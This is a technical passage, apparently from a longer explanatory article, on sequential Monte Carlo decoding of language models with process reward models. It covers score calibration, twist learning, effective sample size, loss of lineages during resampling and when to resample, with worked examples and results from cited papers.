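Some of the apparent overestimation comes from PRMs that score step correctness instead of value. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a PRM this way. Such a model should score a correct first line near 1 even on a problem that the base model solves 5% of the time, so its scores will look inflated next to success rates even if it was trained perfectly.

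For PRMs that do estimate success, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Write q₁ for the success rate of the model that produced the training labels and q₂ for that of the model being decoded. Then

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the training error. The second is the mismatch between the two models, and it is positive whenever a stronger model produced the labels. No amount of training data removes this mismatch, because the PRM's score doesn't depend on which model will finish the text.

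They tested this on problems that combine text and images. When the labels and the success rates came from the same source, a PRM built on InternVL3-8B had errors centred on zero for a familiar kind of problem and much larger errors for a geometry collection held out of training. They then had a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, finish each prefix 16 times. The scores were too high on a familiar collection and even more so on an unfamiliar one. The familiar collection is cleaner evidence of mismatch, because both bracketed terms can contribute to the error on the unfamiliar one.

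If the weaker model succeeds half as often from every prefix, the mismatch doesn't affect resampling, because the factor of one half cancels when the weights are normalised. Mismatch does harm when the weaker model's disadvantage is much larger for some approaches than for others. For example, a strong model might finish an elegant substitution 90% of the time and a long enumeration 60% of the time, while a small model manages 10% and 40%. The PRM then favours the substitution, even though the small model is more likely to succeed with the enumeration.

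Training labels add their own errors:

- Noise. A common recipe finishes a prefix N times and uses the fraction of successes, K/N, as the label. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that this is only an estimate of the success probability. With N = 8 and a true rate of 0.30, the label has a standard deviation of 0.16, and 6% of such prefixes get a label of zero.
- Imbalance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It traces this partly to the training data, where even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake, so positive labels outnumber negative ones.

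The second problem directly affects ranking. If a PRM misses a plausible mistake, the flawed prefix keeps a high score until the consequences become visible, and by then resampling may have replaced sound prefixes with copies of the flawed one.

### Learning a twist by contrast

Zhao and colleagues train the intermediate score specifically for SMC. Their method, contrastive twist learning, starts from the intermediate target π̂_h(x_h) ∝ π_ref(x_h) · ψ(x_h), where ψ is a neural network's twist. At every step h they compare it with π*_h, the distribution of h-token prefixes of texts drawn from π*. The training objective is the sum over steps of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

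KL(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) = Σ π*_h(x_h) log(π*_h(x_h) / π̂_h(x_h))

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree. To reduce it, the training program moves the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ψ over prefixes from π*_h) − (average of ∇ log ψ over prefixes from π̂_h)

This update raises the twist on prefixes of rewarded texts and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist favours. In the example with P and Q, the correct share of P is 55% and the current share is 75%. If the network could set each twist separately, the update would lower log ψ(P) and raise log ψ(Q) in equal steps until the share of P reached 55%.

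The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters for collapse. KL(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) grows without limit as Q's share under the twist approaches zero, because Q holds 45% of π*_h. The reverse divergence, KL(π̂_h ‖ π*_h), would never exceed 0.61 here, even if Q vanished. Zhao and colleagues chose the first order because they hope it will keep imperfect twists at early steps from pruning prefixes that could have earned a high final reward.

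Both averages are hard to compute. For the second, they draw prefixes from a tractable distribution, such as the base model, and reweight them. For the first, they need texts from π*, the distribution the decoder is meant to sample from. If the base model produces rewarded texts often enough, they generate complete texts from it and keep the rewarded ones. But in one of their tasks, stories that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic, a single exact sample can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When exact samples are that rare, they run SMC with the current twists, weight the finished texts by the true reward, and cut them at every length to get training prefixes.

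That substitute can pass a collapse on to the next version of the twist. If the SMC population descends from one opening, all the positive examples begin with that opening, and the network gets no evidence that other openings also lead to rewards. Weighting by the true reward corrects the proportions of the texts in the population but can't add missing ones. Even a few exact samples are therefore valuable as a check on training.

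Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of learning twists by measuring KL(π* ‖ q), where lower is better and q is the distribution of texts generated when the twist steers each token, without resampling.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning: match each twist to the average at the next token | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
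| SIXO: tell prefixes of π* from prefixes of the base model | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE: predict the outcome of base-model completions | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |

FUDGE, the closest of the four to how people train a value-estimating PRM, came last in two tasks and third in the other. Contrastive learning did best in the first two tasks, where the positive examples were approximate. In the third, exact positive examples were available, and SIXO, which can also draw its negative examples exactly, did slightly better. The models were small (a 33-million-parameter story model and GPT-2 Medium) and the texts were short, so the ranking may not carry over to long mathematical solutions.

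### How to run the check

We can measure V* for any prefix by having the base model finish it many times. Park and colleagues do this for every prefix of a set of sampled solutions. A cheaper version for a decoder might look like this:

1. Take 50 problems of the kind and difficulty that the decoder will face, and sample four solutions to each from the base model without resampling.
2. Cut each solution after the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th step. The cuts should fall where the decoder would cut. Golowich and colleagues found PRM scores often unreliable when a block ended in the middle of a sentence or formula, so they moved each cut back to the last full stop, line break or similar mark.
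3. Score every prefix, then finish it 16 times with the same base model and the same sampling temperature as in use. This takes 50 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 12,800 completions.
4. At each depth, compare scores with success rates, and compare only prefixes of the same problem when judging the order.

The last restriction matters because a PRM can look accurate just by recognising which problems are easy. If it gives every prefix 0.9 on an easy problem and 0.2 on a hard one, and these are the right averages, it is well calibrated but useless for choosing among eight particles on the same problem. Park and colleagues warn of a related problem with expected calibration error, a common metric that groups predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each with the observed success rate. A predictor that returns the overall average success rate for every input gets a perfect result.

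Sixteen completions are too few to judge a single pair. At a success rate of 0.30 the standard error is 0.11, and distinguishing 0.30 from 0.25 at two standard errors would take over 600 completions of each prefix. But four solutions to each of 50 problems give 300 pairs per depth, which can be pooled. For example, one can take all pairs whose scores differ by a factor of about three and compare the overall success rates of the higher-scoring and lower-scoring prefixes. If the rates are 45% and 15%, the scores have the right scale. If they are 30% and 25%, the order is right on average but k is about 6. If they are equal, the score provides no usable information at that depth.

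| Finding at a given depth | Effect on resampling with the ratio rule |
|---|---|
| All scores too high by the same factor | None |
| Right order, exaggerated differences | Good prefixes disappear too often; a smaller power of the score helps |
| Order no better than chance | The program deletes prefixes at random; no rescaling helps |
| Order worse than chance | The program favours the weaker prefixes |

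The test is also worth repeating on prefixes from real decoder runs. Resampling favors high scores, so it disproportionately keeps prefixes whose scores are too high. A PRM whose errors average to zero on ordinary prefixes can therefore overrate the ones the decoder keeps.

If the scores fail the test, the PRM can be retrained. Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate. In its usual form, it raises the odds p/(1 − p) to a fixed power, which never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't turn a 0.9 into a 0.3. They replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They trained it on success rates measured from a base model's completions, so the fix is specific to that model.

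Qiao and colleagues combine several PRMs and give more weight to those with low scores. This doesn't change the odds between two prefixes if the PRMs agree on the score of each. But suppose one prefix gets 0.6 from both of two PRMs, and another gets 0.3 from one and 0.9 from the other. Both average 0.6, but with a moderate setting the second prefix's combined score drops to about 0.44, while the first's stays at 0.6. This caution makes sense for estimating success reliably, but in a particle population it penalises the unfamiliar openings on which the PRMs are least reliable, which could speed up the loss of alternatives.

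### Wrong scores in a controlled test

On mathematics problems, sampling from π* takes too much computation for anyone to measure a decoder's error directly. Golowich and colleagues built a task where sampling is easy by prompting Qwen3-0.6B to write a short story and using the model's own distribution for that prompt as the target. The true value function is then 1 for every prefix, so all weights should be equal and resampling can only do harm.

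They then supplied 50 wrong scores. Each came from a variant of the prompt that asked for a different style, such as a news article. With π_i as the model's distribution under variant i, the score of a prefix of h tokens, out of 64, was

V̂(x_h) = (π_i(x_h) / π_ref(x_h))^(2(1 − h/64))

At token 32 the exponent is 1, so the intermediate target is exactly the distribution of news articles. By token 64 the exponent is 0 and every text scores 1. The scores are therefore misleading early but exact at the end, so an unlimited number of particles would recover completely.

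Golowich and colleagues ran the decoder with 32 particles 200 times for each of the 50 scores and measured how far the average log-probabilities of its tokens were from those of genuine samples. They compared this sampling error with the KL divergence between the true and approximate intermediate targets at token 32. The correlation across the scores was 0.81, and they saw similar results with three other sets of prompts and with milder distortions. So using 32 particles did not correct the errors in the early scores, and the sampling error tended to be larger when those scores were less accurate.

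The experiment isolates the effect of the scores well, since nothing else varied. But its errors are artificial because they consistently favour one style and fade on a set schedule, whereas a PRM may misjudge one line badly and judge the next one well. The measure of success also penalises a lack of variety, so a decoder that wrote excellent stories of only one type would do badly.

### When sharper scores give more correct answers

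Golowich and colleagues then found nearly the opposite in mathematics, where scores further from the true values often gave higher accuracy. They chose ten MATH500 problems, decoded a small Qwen2.5 model with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and varied the inverse temperature λ of the PRM's output, which makes the scores more extreme as it increases. For each λ, they estimated the χ² divergence between the true and approximate intermediate targets and recorded how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct.

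They suspect that sharper scores remove incorrect partial solutions more effectively while also missing some of the correct ones, and that the divergence punishes the second effect heavily. A small calculation supports this. Suppose a problem has two correct approaches, each with half of π*, and compare two populations of finished solutions:

| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Wrong solutions | χ² divergence | Accuracy |
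|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild scores | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Sharp scores | 99% | 1% | 0% | 24 | 100% |

The divergence is the sum of π*²/π̂ over the approaches, minus 1, so an approach with π* = 0.5 but only 1% of the population contributes 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the sum. Accuracy doesn't depend on which correct approach the solution takes, but in the story task, losing one type of text counted as an error even if the remaining texts were good.

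The way λ changes the scores may also contribute. For a PRM that labels prefixes "good" or "bad", λ raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power λ. With λ = 4, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.996 and 0.165, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to 6. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 both become almost exactly 1, so the ratio between them shrinks. This removes prefixes that already had low scores and gives the good ones nearly equal scores, which is gentler than raising the score itself to a high power.

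Sharpening also changes the last selection, because the PRM stands in for the final reward. If correct and wrong solutions are equally common and the PRM gives them 0.8 and 0.4, mild scores leave one wrong solution for every two correct ones. Sharpening to λ = 4 reduces this to one in seven. Part of the gain on MATH500 could therefore come from the final selection rather than from early resampling. The experiment changed λ everywhere, so it can't separate the two effects.

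Overconfident scores can help or hurt accuracy, depending on whether they rank the prefixes in the right order. In the example with P and Q, the true values give each finished text a 27.7% chance of being correct. Exaggerated scores of 0.9 for P and 0.3 for Q raise this to 28.8%, because they move particles to P, the better prefix. If the PRM had the order wrong and scored P at 0.3 and Q at 0.9, the chance would fall to 26.3%. It is therefore useful to measure how often the PRM ranks prefixes correctly at each depth.

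The results of Giannone and colleagues fit this reading better than they first appear to. Entropic annealing, their remedy, flattens the weights only during the first half of the steps. It raised accuracy on most of their benchmarks, including AIME problems with the weaker PRM. Both papers would be consistent with scores that are flat early, when the ranking is doubtful, and sharp late, when mistakes have become visible. Giannone and colleagues concede that the method can't compensate for a PRM whose signal is consistently inaccurate.

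Ten problems are a small sample, and "often" allows exceptions. It also matters that the final particle is chosen at random. Many users instead pick the highest-scoring particle, so they need at least one correct text in the population. The share of problems for which this holds is called oracle coverage, and it can fall while the accuracy of a random particle rises. Suppose 0.30 and 0.25 are a PRM's well-calibrated averages over prefixes similar to P and Q, rather than the success rates of P and Q themselves. Some of these prefixes are sound and always succeed, while the rest contain a fatal mistake. Keeping only P raises the accuracy of a random particle from 27.7% to 30%. But all the copies of P now succeed or fail together, so the chance that the population contains a correct answer is also 30%. If both prefixes had survived and their faults were independent, that chance would have been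 1 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 47.5%.

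## Measure collapse during decoding

A decoder can start with eight openings, lose seven of them, and still return eight different texts, because copies of a prefix diverge as they continue. To detect the loss, the program has to keep a record during the run, but this adds little overhead because the record needs only the weights and a list of copied particles. Many programs log only the effective sample size (ESS), which measures how even the weights are and doesn't count the surviving openings.

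### Effective sample size

The ESS is the number of equally weighted particles that would give as precise an estimate as the weighted population does. Suppose we estimate some quantity, such as the share of texts that end correctly, by the weighted average Σ wᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the value for particle i. If the particles are independent and each value has variance σ², the estimate has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² (treating the weights as fixed). A plain average of n independent values has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

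ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) is N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the eight-particle example, the squares of the weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02) add up to 0.3088, so the ESS is 1/0.3088, or about 3.2.

An equivalent formula uses the variance of the importance weights, and Giannone and colleagues trace it to work by Kong in 1992 and Liu in 1996:

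ESS = N / (1 + V)

Here V is the variance of the weights after they are rescaled to average 1. In the example, the rescaled weights range from 0.16 to 4.0, V is 1.47, and 8/(1 + 1.47) is again 3.2. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* (2013) explains that the formula comes from a low-order Taylor expansion in which the quantity being estimated drops out. The same ESS therefore applies to every quantity, but only approximately.

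The rescaling is easy to get wrong. Giannone and colleagues write the formula with the variance of weights that sum to 1. For the same eight particles, that gives V = 0.026 and an ESS of 7.8, and the ESS could never fall below 7.1, even if one particle held all the weight. Their pseudocode uses 1/Σ wᵢ², so the error probably didn't affect their experiments, but someone who copied the variance formula would never detect a collapse.

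They also track the normalised entropy,

H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ / log N

which is 1 for equal weights and 0 when one particle holds everything. In the example it is 0.74, while ESS/N is 0.40. Entropy is higher because it gives light particles more influence. The lightest particle contributes 5% of the entropy but only 0.1% of the sum of squares. The two numbers therefore need different thresholds, and a warning set at 0.5 would go off for ESS/N here but not for the entropy. (Some statisticians define the ESS as the exponential of the unnormalised entropy, which would be 4.6.)

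### Reading a low or a high value

A low ESS means that the scores separate the particles strongly, which is good if the scores are right. For example, on a hard problem the base model might finish one of eight openings correctly 30% of the time and each of the other seven 2% of the time. With exact scores, the ESS is 2.1. Resampling on these weights raises the average chance that a finished text is correct from 5.5% to 21%, so in this case the ESS is low at the step where resampling helps most.

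The ESS can also be high when every prefix is almost certain to fail. If all eight prefixes contain the same fatal mistake and the PRM gives each of them 0.9, the ESS is 8. It is also 8 if all eight have the same tiny chance of success.

The weight formula limits how low the effective sample size (ESS) can go. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the largest weight is at most η times the smallest, the ESS of N particles is at least 4ηN/(η + 1)². A decoder that sets its weights to exp(score) at every step, with scores between 0 and 1, has η of at most e, so its ESS never falls below about 79% of N. The logged ESS therefore stays high even while repeated resampling multiplies the odds in favour of one prefix.

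Giannone and colleagues give two different formulas for the weight. Their main text uses exp(score), but their pseudocode takes the logarithm of the score first, which makes the weight the score itself. They also report that a look-ahead procedure, which runs only when the ESS is at most half of N, ran in 10–12% of steps. The bound above implies that it could never have run with exp(score), so their filter probably used the score itself. In the earlier example with ten events, this gives odds of 58 instead of 7.4.

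### Why resampling hides the loss

Equal-weight resampling gives every resulting particle the weight 1/N, so the ESS returns to N regardless of what the resampling deleted. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* describes the ESS as measuring the mismatch between proposal and target accumulated since the last resampling. It therefore does not reflect earlier losses.

Ahmadi and colleagues state the problem as a proposition about multinomial resampling. If N particles come from N distinct lineages and all have weight 1/N, the ESS is N both before and after resampling. All N draws miss a given lineage with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, so the expected number of surviving prefixes is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ), which generalizes the formula from the eight-particle example.

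Multinomial resampling of N = 16 equally weighted particles keeps an average of 10.3 distinct lineages, or 64%. This fraction falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as N grows. Repeating the resampling with equal weights reduces the average to about 7.7 lineages, then 6.3, then 5.3, while the ESS stays at 16. The size of this loss is specific to multinomial resampling, since other schemes can keep every lineage when the weights are exactly equal.

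The ESS does not detect shared ancestry because its derivation assumes independent particles, and copies of one prefix are not independent. Suppose resampling leaves eight particles in lineages of four, two, one and one. The ESS is 8, but if the copies in each lineage still had identical values, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 1/(0.5² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.125²) = 2.9 independent particles. As the copies diverge, the equivalent number of independent particles rises from 2.9 towards 8, by an amount that depends on how much the shared prefix determines the ending.

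Resampling restores the ESS even when the particles share only a few ancestors, though researchers often read a restored ESS as a sign of health. *BayesJudge* (2026), which uses 300 particles to estimate the biases of human and language-model judges, plots an ESS that decays over 20 to 60 items and jumps back to nearly 300 at each resampling event. It calls this saw-tooth the hallmark of healthy filtering. The decay is informative, because the weights became uneven faster on items where human and model judgments conflicted. But the graph would look the same if all 300 particles descended from three.

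*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which introduced the confidence-guided decoder that Ahmadi and colleagues later examined, gives a similar reading. With LLaDA-1.5 and four particles, it reports a final ESS between 2.65 and 3.52 on four sets of problems and takes this as evidence of reasonable diversity. These values show that no single particle held all the weight at the end. However, one multinomial resampling event on four equally weighted lineages leaves only 2.7 of them on average, even though the ESS is 4 afterward. The highest reported value, 3.52, came from mathematics problems. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran the same method with 16 particles on MATH-500, only 2.7 lineages survived, the fewest of the four sets for that model. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because their population sizes differ, but they give opposite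 impressions of the same decoder.

### Carrying a founder's label

Counting lineages takes one integer per particle. The program gives the N founding particles the labels 1 to N, with different labels even if their first lines happen to be identical. Whenever it copies a particle, it copies the label too. If the particle in slot k after an event is a copy of the one in slot Aₖ before it, then

new label of slot k = old label of slot Aₖ

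The number of different labels in the population is the number of surviving lineages. Extension and weighting leave the labels alone.

The log below comes from an invented run with eight particles and multinomial resampling after every step. The weights are only mildly uneven, with half the particles weighing 1.5 times as much as the other half at each step. Letters stand for the labels.

| Event | ESS before | ESS after | Labels after the event | Lineages | Particles lost |
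|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8 | A B C D E F G H | 8 | – |
| 1 | 7.7 | 8 | A A B D D E G G | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8 | A A A D D E G G | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8 | A A A A D D D G | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 8 | A A A A D D D G | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 8 | A A A A A D D D | 2 | 3 |

The ESS never drops below 7.7, yet six of the eight openings are gone after five resampling events. This loss is typical, since five multinomial events would leave only 2.5 lineages on average even with exactly equal weights. The resampling also served little purpose, because a program that resampled only when the ESS fell below N/2 would usually have skipped all five events.

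In decoders that use a resampling threshold, the ESS falls before each resampling step and recovers immediately afterwards. It should be logged before resampling, because resampling to equal weights always resets it to N.

The last column counts particles that left no copy at an event. This differs from the number of lost lineages. Event 4 deleted three particles but no lineage, because each had a surviving relative. The count is most useful when compared with the loss expected by chance under equal weights, which is 5.7 particles per event for multinomial resampling with 16 particles. Ahmadi and colleagues measured 9.1 for LLaDA-1.5 and 11.7 for Dream-7B on GSM8K, so uneven weights account for about 3.4 and 6.0 of these losses.

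Many solutions begin by restating the problem, and losing seven of eight restatements does no harm. The program can therefore assign a second set of labels later, for example after the fifth step, and count how many of the prefixes that existed then have surviving descendants. Comparing this count with the one from labels assigned at the prompt shows whether the population narrowed before or after the approach in each solution was set.

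### Distinct texts and distinct answers

Distinct finished texts need to be counted separately from lineages, because one lineage can produce many different texts and separate lineages can arrive at the same text. In their paper on power sampling, Ahmadi and colleagues count distinct texts by merging those that agree token for token. Both cases occurred in their experiments with diffusion models, which used 16 particles, multinomial resampling and the model's own confidence as the score.

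| Model | Problems | Surviving lineages | Distinct texts | Oracle coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | MATH-500 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 54.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | GSM8K | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | HumanEval | 3.0 | 2.5 | 50.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | MBPP | 10.4 | 5.9 | 55.6% |
| Dream-7B | MATH-500 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 44.2% |
| Dream-7B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 1.2 | 78.5% |
| Dream-7B | HumanEval | 1.3 | 3.1 | 49.4% |
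| Dream-7B | MBPP | 1.9 | 5.0 | 62.2% |

On MATH-500, LLaDA-1.5 produced 6.9 different texts from 2.7 lineages, so copies of the same particle diverged. On MBPP, it kept 10.4 lineages but produced only 5.9 different programs, probably because short tasks have few natural solutions. The worst case is Dream-7B on GSM8K, where the decoder used the computation of 16 particles but typically returned one text.

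The table also gives a reason not to compare lineage counts across tasks. On MBPP, Dream-7B kept far fewer lineages than LLaDA-1.5 but had higher coverage. Keeping only one opening does little harm when the model usually chooses a good one.

A count of distinct texts can also exaggerate diversity, since changing one comma makes a new text. On problems with short answers, counting distinct final answers is stricter. Giannone and colleagues use a graded measure, the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of tokens in either text that appear in both. A changed comma barely affects it, but it ignores order, so the distance between a correct derivation and a scrambled one may be close to zero. Giannone and colleagues also use distances between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning.

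### Replaying the run after grading

If the program saves which particles were copied at every resampling event, we can trace each correct answer back to its founder and see how much weight that lineage held along the way. Ahmadi and colleagues did this for GSM8K. For every problem with a correct final answer, they recorded the highest deletion probability that any correct lineage had faced. A lineage with total weight w has a deletion probability of (1 − w)¹⁶.

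With LLaDA-1.5 under multinomial resampling, the median was 0.63, which corresponds to a lineage with 2.9% of the weight, less than half of an equal share. The figure was above 0.8 on a quarter of the problems. Lineages that led to correct answers had thus often held little weight earlier in the run.

The median for Dream-7B was only 0.12, but its lineages were not safer. When a single lineage remains, it holds all the weight and resampling can't delete it. The statistic also leaves out every correct lineage that the program deleted, because a deleted prefix never produces an answer to grade. It can show that surviving lineages were nearly deleted, but counting the correct lineages that were deleted requires another experiment, such as finishing the deleted prefixes separately.

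### Does collapse cause wrong answers?

Two groups report that runs with uneven weights fail more often. In *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues ran an adaptive SMC decoder for the power distribution and found that a low minimum ESS/N over a run strongly predicted failure. Giannone and colleagues plotted pass@1, the chance that one returned answer is correct, against ESS/N for AIME 2025 and reported a strong positive correlation.

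Problem difficulty could produce both results even if collapse did no harm. On an easy problem nearly every opening works, so the scores are similar, the ESS is high and the answer is right. On a hard problem like the one with chances of 30% and 2%, the ESS is low and the answer is usually wrong, even though resampling improved the odds almost fourfold.

Solution length adds to this in the first study. If each step has a 5% chance of a sharp drop in the ESS, a 10-step solution has a 40% chance of at least one drop, and a 40-step solution has an 87% chance. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so the minimum ESS over a run would predict failure even if the drops were harmless. The decoder of Wang and colleagues also adapts the number of particles, N, to the difficulty of the problem.

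Giannone and colleagues pooled runs with different numbers of particles, but that probably doesn't explain their correlation. ESS/N can't fall below 1/N, which is 50% for two particles and 3% for 32. Small populations therefore tend to have high ESS/N but usually have lower accuracy, so pooling would weaken a positive correlation between the two. Problem difficulty remains the more likely explanation, because it varies greatly across AIME problems.

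One way to control for problem difficulty is to measure the base model's success rate on each problem from independent samples, then test whether the ESS still predicts failure among problems with similar rates. Running the decoder many times on one problem is a stronger control because it holds difficulty constant. However, a run that happens to find the only good opening will have a low ESS and a high chance of success, so the comparison can hide harm from collapse in other runs.

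Experiments that change the population directly are more convincing. Entropic annealing is one such change, and the two-particle runs of Giannone and colleagues are an accidental control for it. Annealing starts only if the ESS falls below half of N, which can't happen with two particles because the ESS is never below 1. The annealed and standard filters still differed by 2 to 4 percentage points on AIME with two Qwen2.5 models, and the standard filter was ahead in three of the four comparisons. These differences must come from chance or from the different resampling schemes in the two programs. With 32 particles, the annealed filter was ahead by 0, 2, 7 and 13 points, so the larger gains look real. But annealing changes the ESS, the lineages and the target together, so the gains can't be attributed to diversity alone.

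Ahmadi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of losing lineages. They kept the model, scores, problems and selection rule fixed and replaced multinomial resampling with a method that preserves more lineages. Oracle coverage rose in all twelve settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 points. On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5 and the model's own confidence as the score, the new method covered 60 problems that multinomial resampling missed, while the reverse was true of 15. The method includes a step that raises the lightest weights and so changes the target, but coverage still rose in seven of the eight settings tested without that step. This is good evidence that losing lineages eliminates correct answers in these two diffusion models with 16 particles. The evidence on the accuracy of the returned answer is weaker, because six of the twelve confidence intervals include zero.

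Wang and colleagues found that the choice of resampling scheme made little difference, which seems to contradict this result. The two results are compatible if the schemes Wang and colleagues compared all delete about the same number of lineages. For example, Ahmadi and colleagues found that switching from multinomial to systematic resampling, another equal-weight scheme, preserved only one more of 16 lineages on GSM8K and left coverage unchanged.

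A randomised test would separate the effect of losing lineages from the effects of problem difficulty and the weights. An experimenter would grow eight openings to a chosen step without resampling, keep k of them at random, copy each survivor 8/k times, and let all eight particles finish independently. They would repeat this on the same problems with k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The ESS is 8 in every version at the moment of copying, so only the number of lineages differs.

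The result depends on the point in the text at which solutions succeed or fail. Suppose 10% of openings always lead to a correct answer and the rest never do. Coverage would be 10% with one opening, 19% with two, 34% with four and 57% with eight. If instead each text had an independent 10% chance of being correct, determined by later steps, coverage would be 57% for every k. Running the test at several depths would show when losing openings starts to substantially reduce coverage.

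The same set-up can test for premature commitment by comparing the coverage of two openings the decoder chooses by score with that of two chosen at random. If the scored pair has no better coverage, the scores did not yet justify deleting the other six openings.

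## Decide when to resample

If a decoder never resamples, most of the weight ends up on one or two texts, but if it resamples constantly, the texts end up sharing nearly all their words. In simple cases we can calculate how quickly each problem builds up, which gives a rough idea of how often to resample.

### How fast the weights spread

Suppose each step adds an independent, normally distributed amount with variance s² to the logarithm of every particle's weight. With s² = 0.1, a typical step multiplies or divides a weight by about 1.4. After t steps the log weights have variance ts², and the ESS of a large population is roughly

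ESS/N ≈ exp(−t s²)

With s² = 0.1, the ESS falls to half of N after 7 steps and to 0.7% of N after 50. Keeping an ESS of 8 for 50 steps would take about 1,200 particles. (With 16 particles the ESS can't fall below 1, so the formula only describes the early part of such a run.)

This model suits weights that accumulate, as they do when the target is the power distribution, when the program multiplies step scores together, or when a draft model proposes the tokens. The ratio rule behaves differently if the base model extends the particles. The earlier scores cancel, so until the first resampling event a particle's weight is proportional to its current score V̂. For scores between 0 and 1, V̂² is at most V̂, and therefore

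ESS = (Σ V̂)² / Σ V̂² ≥ Σ V̂

Eight particles with an average score of 0.6 have an ESS of at least 4.8, so a threshold of N/2 (here, 4) can't trigger resampling. If a PRM scores nearly every prefix above 0.5, the decoder may run to the end without resampling.

### How fast lineages merge

Under multinomial resampling with equal weights, every new particle picks its parent at random from the N old ones, so two particles have the same parent with probability 1/N. Now trace the final population backwards. If it has k distinct ancestors at some point, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that some pair merges at the next event back is about k(k − 1)/(2N), and the average wait for a merger is 2N/(k(k − 1)) events. Adding up the waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives

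2N · (1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/((N − 1)N)) = 2(N − 1)

Resampling reduces 16 lineages to one in about 30 events, even if the scores carry no information. This estimate is loose while the number of surviving lineages is close to the number of particles, N, but most of the events come later. Twelve of the 16 lineages disappear in about six events, while the last two coexist for 16 on average. About 2N/(e + 2) lineages survive e events.

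Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, prove that the expected number of resampling events back to the common ancestor of all N particles is at most a constant times N log N, however long the run. They assume multinomial resampling and weights that stay within fixed bounds. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, show that as N grows, the family tree of a few sampled particles approaches Kingman's coalescent, a population genetics model in which every pair of lineages merges independently at the same rate. The number of events back to the sampled particles' common ancestor then grows in proportion to N. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) proves the same limit under a simpler condition.

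Uneven weights speed up the merging. Koskela and colleagues note that under multinomial resampling, two particles share a parent with probability Σwᵢ², which is 1/ESS. In the eight-particle example from the first section, the ESS was 3.2, so the probability was 31%, compared with 12.5% with equal weights.

These figures rule out multinomial resampling after every token. If 16 particles generate 500 tokens each, their most recent common ancestor lies about 30 tokens from the end, so all 16 texts share roughly the first 470 tokens. Uneven weights would make the shared part longer.

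### Why a threshold near N/2 is reasonable

Resampling less often gives the weights more time to become uneven, so each resampling merges more lineages. If the program resamples every m steps, two particles share a parent with probability exp(ms²)/N at each resampling, or exp(ms²)/(mN) per step. This rate is lowest at m = 1/s², when the ESS has fallen to N/e, or 37% of N. The table compares other thresholds for a large population with s² = 0.1.

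| Resample when the ESS falls to | Steps between events | Rate of merging, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 N | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 N | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 N | 7 | 1.06 |
| 0.37 N | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 N | 14 | 1.06 |
| 0.10 N | 23 | 1.6 |

Thresholds of N/2 and N/4 lose lineages at the same rate, but N/2 keeps the weights more even between resampling events. Varying s² changes the number of steps but not the last column.

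The calculation treats every difference in weight as noise. If the weights instead separate sound prefixes from ones with a fatal mistake, merging is what the user wants, and resampling earlier saves computation. The calculation also assumes multinomial resampling, and with few particles the ESS falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

With an ESS threshold, the particles determine when the program resamples, so proofs that assume fixed resampling times don't apply directly. *On adaptive resampling strategies for sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra, 2012) compares the adaptive algorithm with a simpler reference algorithm and extends the reference algorithm's convergence results to the adaptive one. *On the role of interaction in sequential Monte Carlo algorithms* (Whiteley, Lee and Heine, 2013) proves that under suitable conditions the adaptive filter converges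 uniformly over time, so the number of particles doesn't have to grow with the length of the run.

These convergence results are more reassuring for a tracker, which estimates the current state, than for a decoder, which returns the whole path. Jacob and colleagues point out that a particle filter's error in estimating the current state stays constant over time, while its error for the whole path typically grows at least quadratically. The convergence results also don't show which threshold is best for 16 particles.

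### Every token, every step or every block

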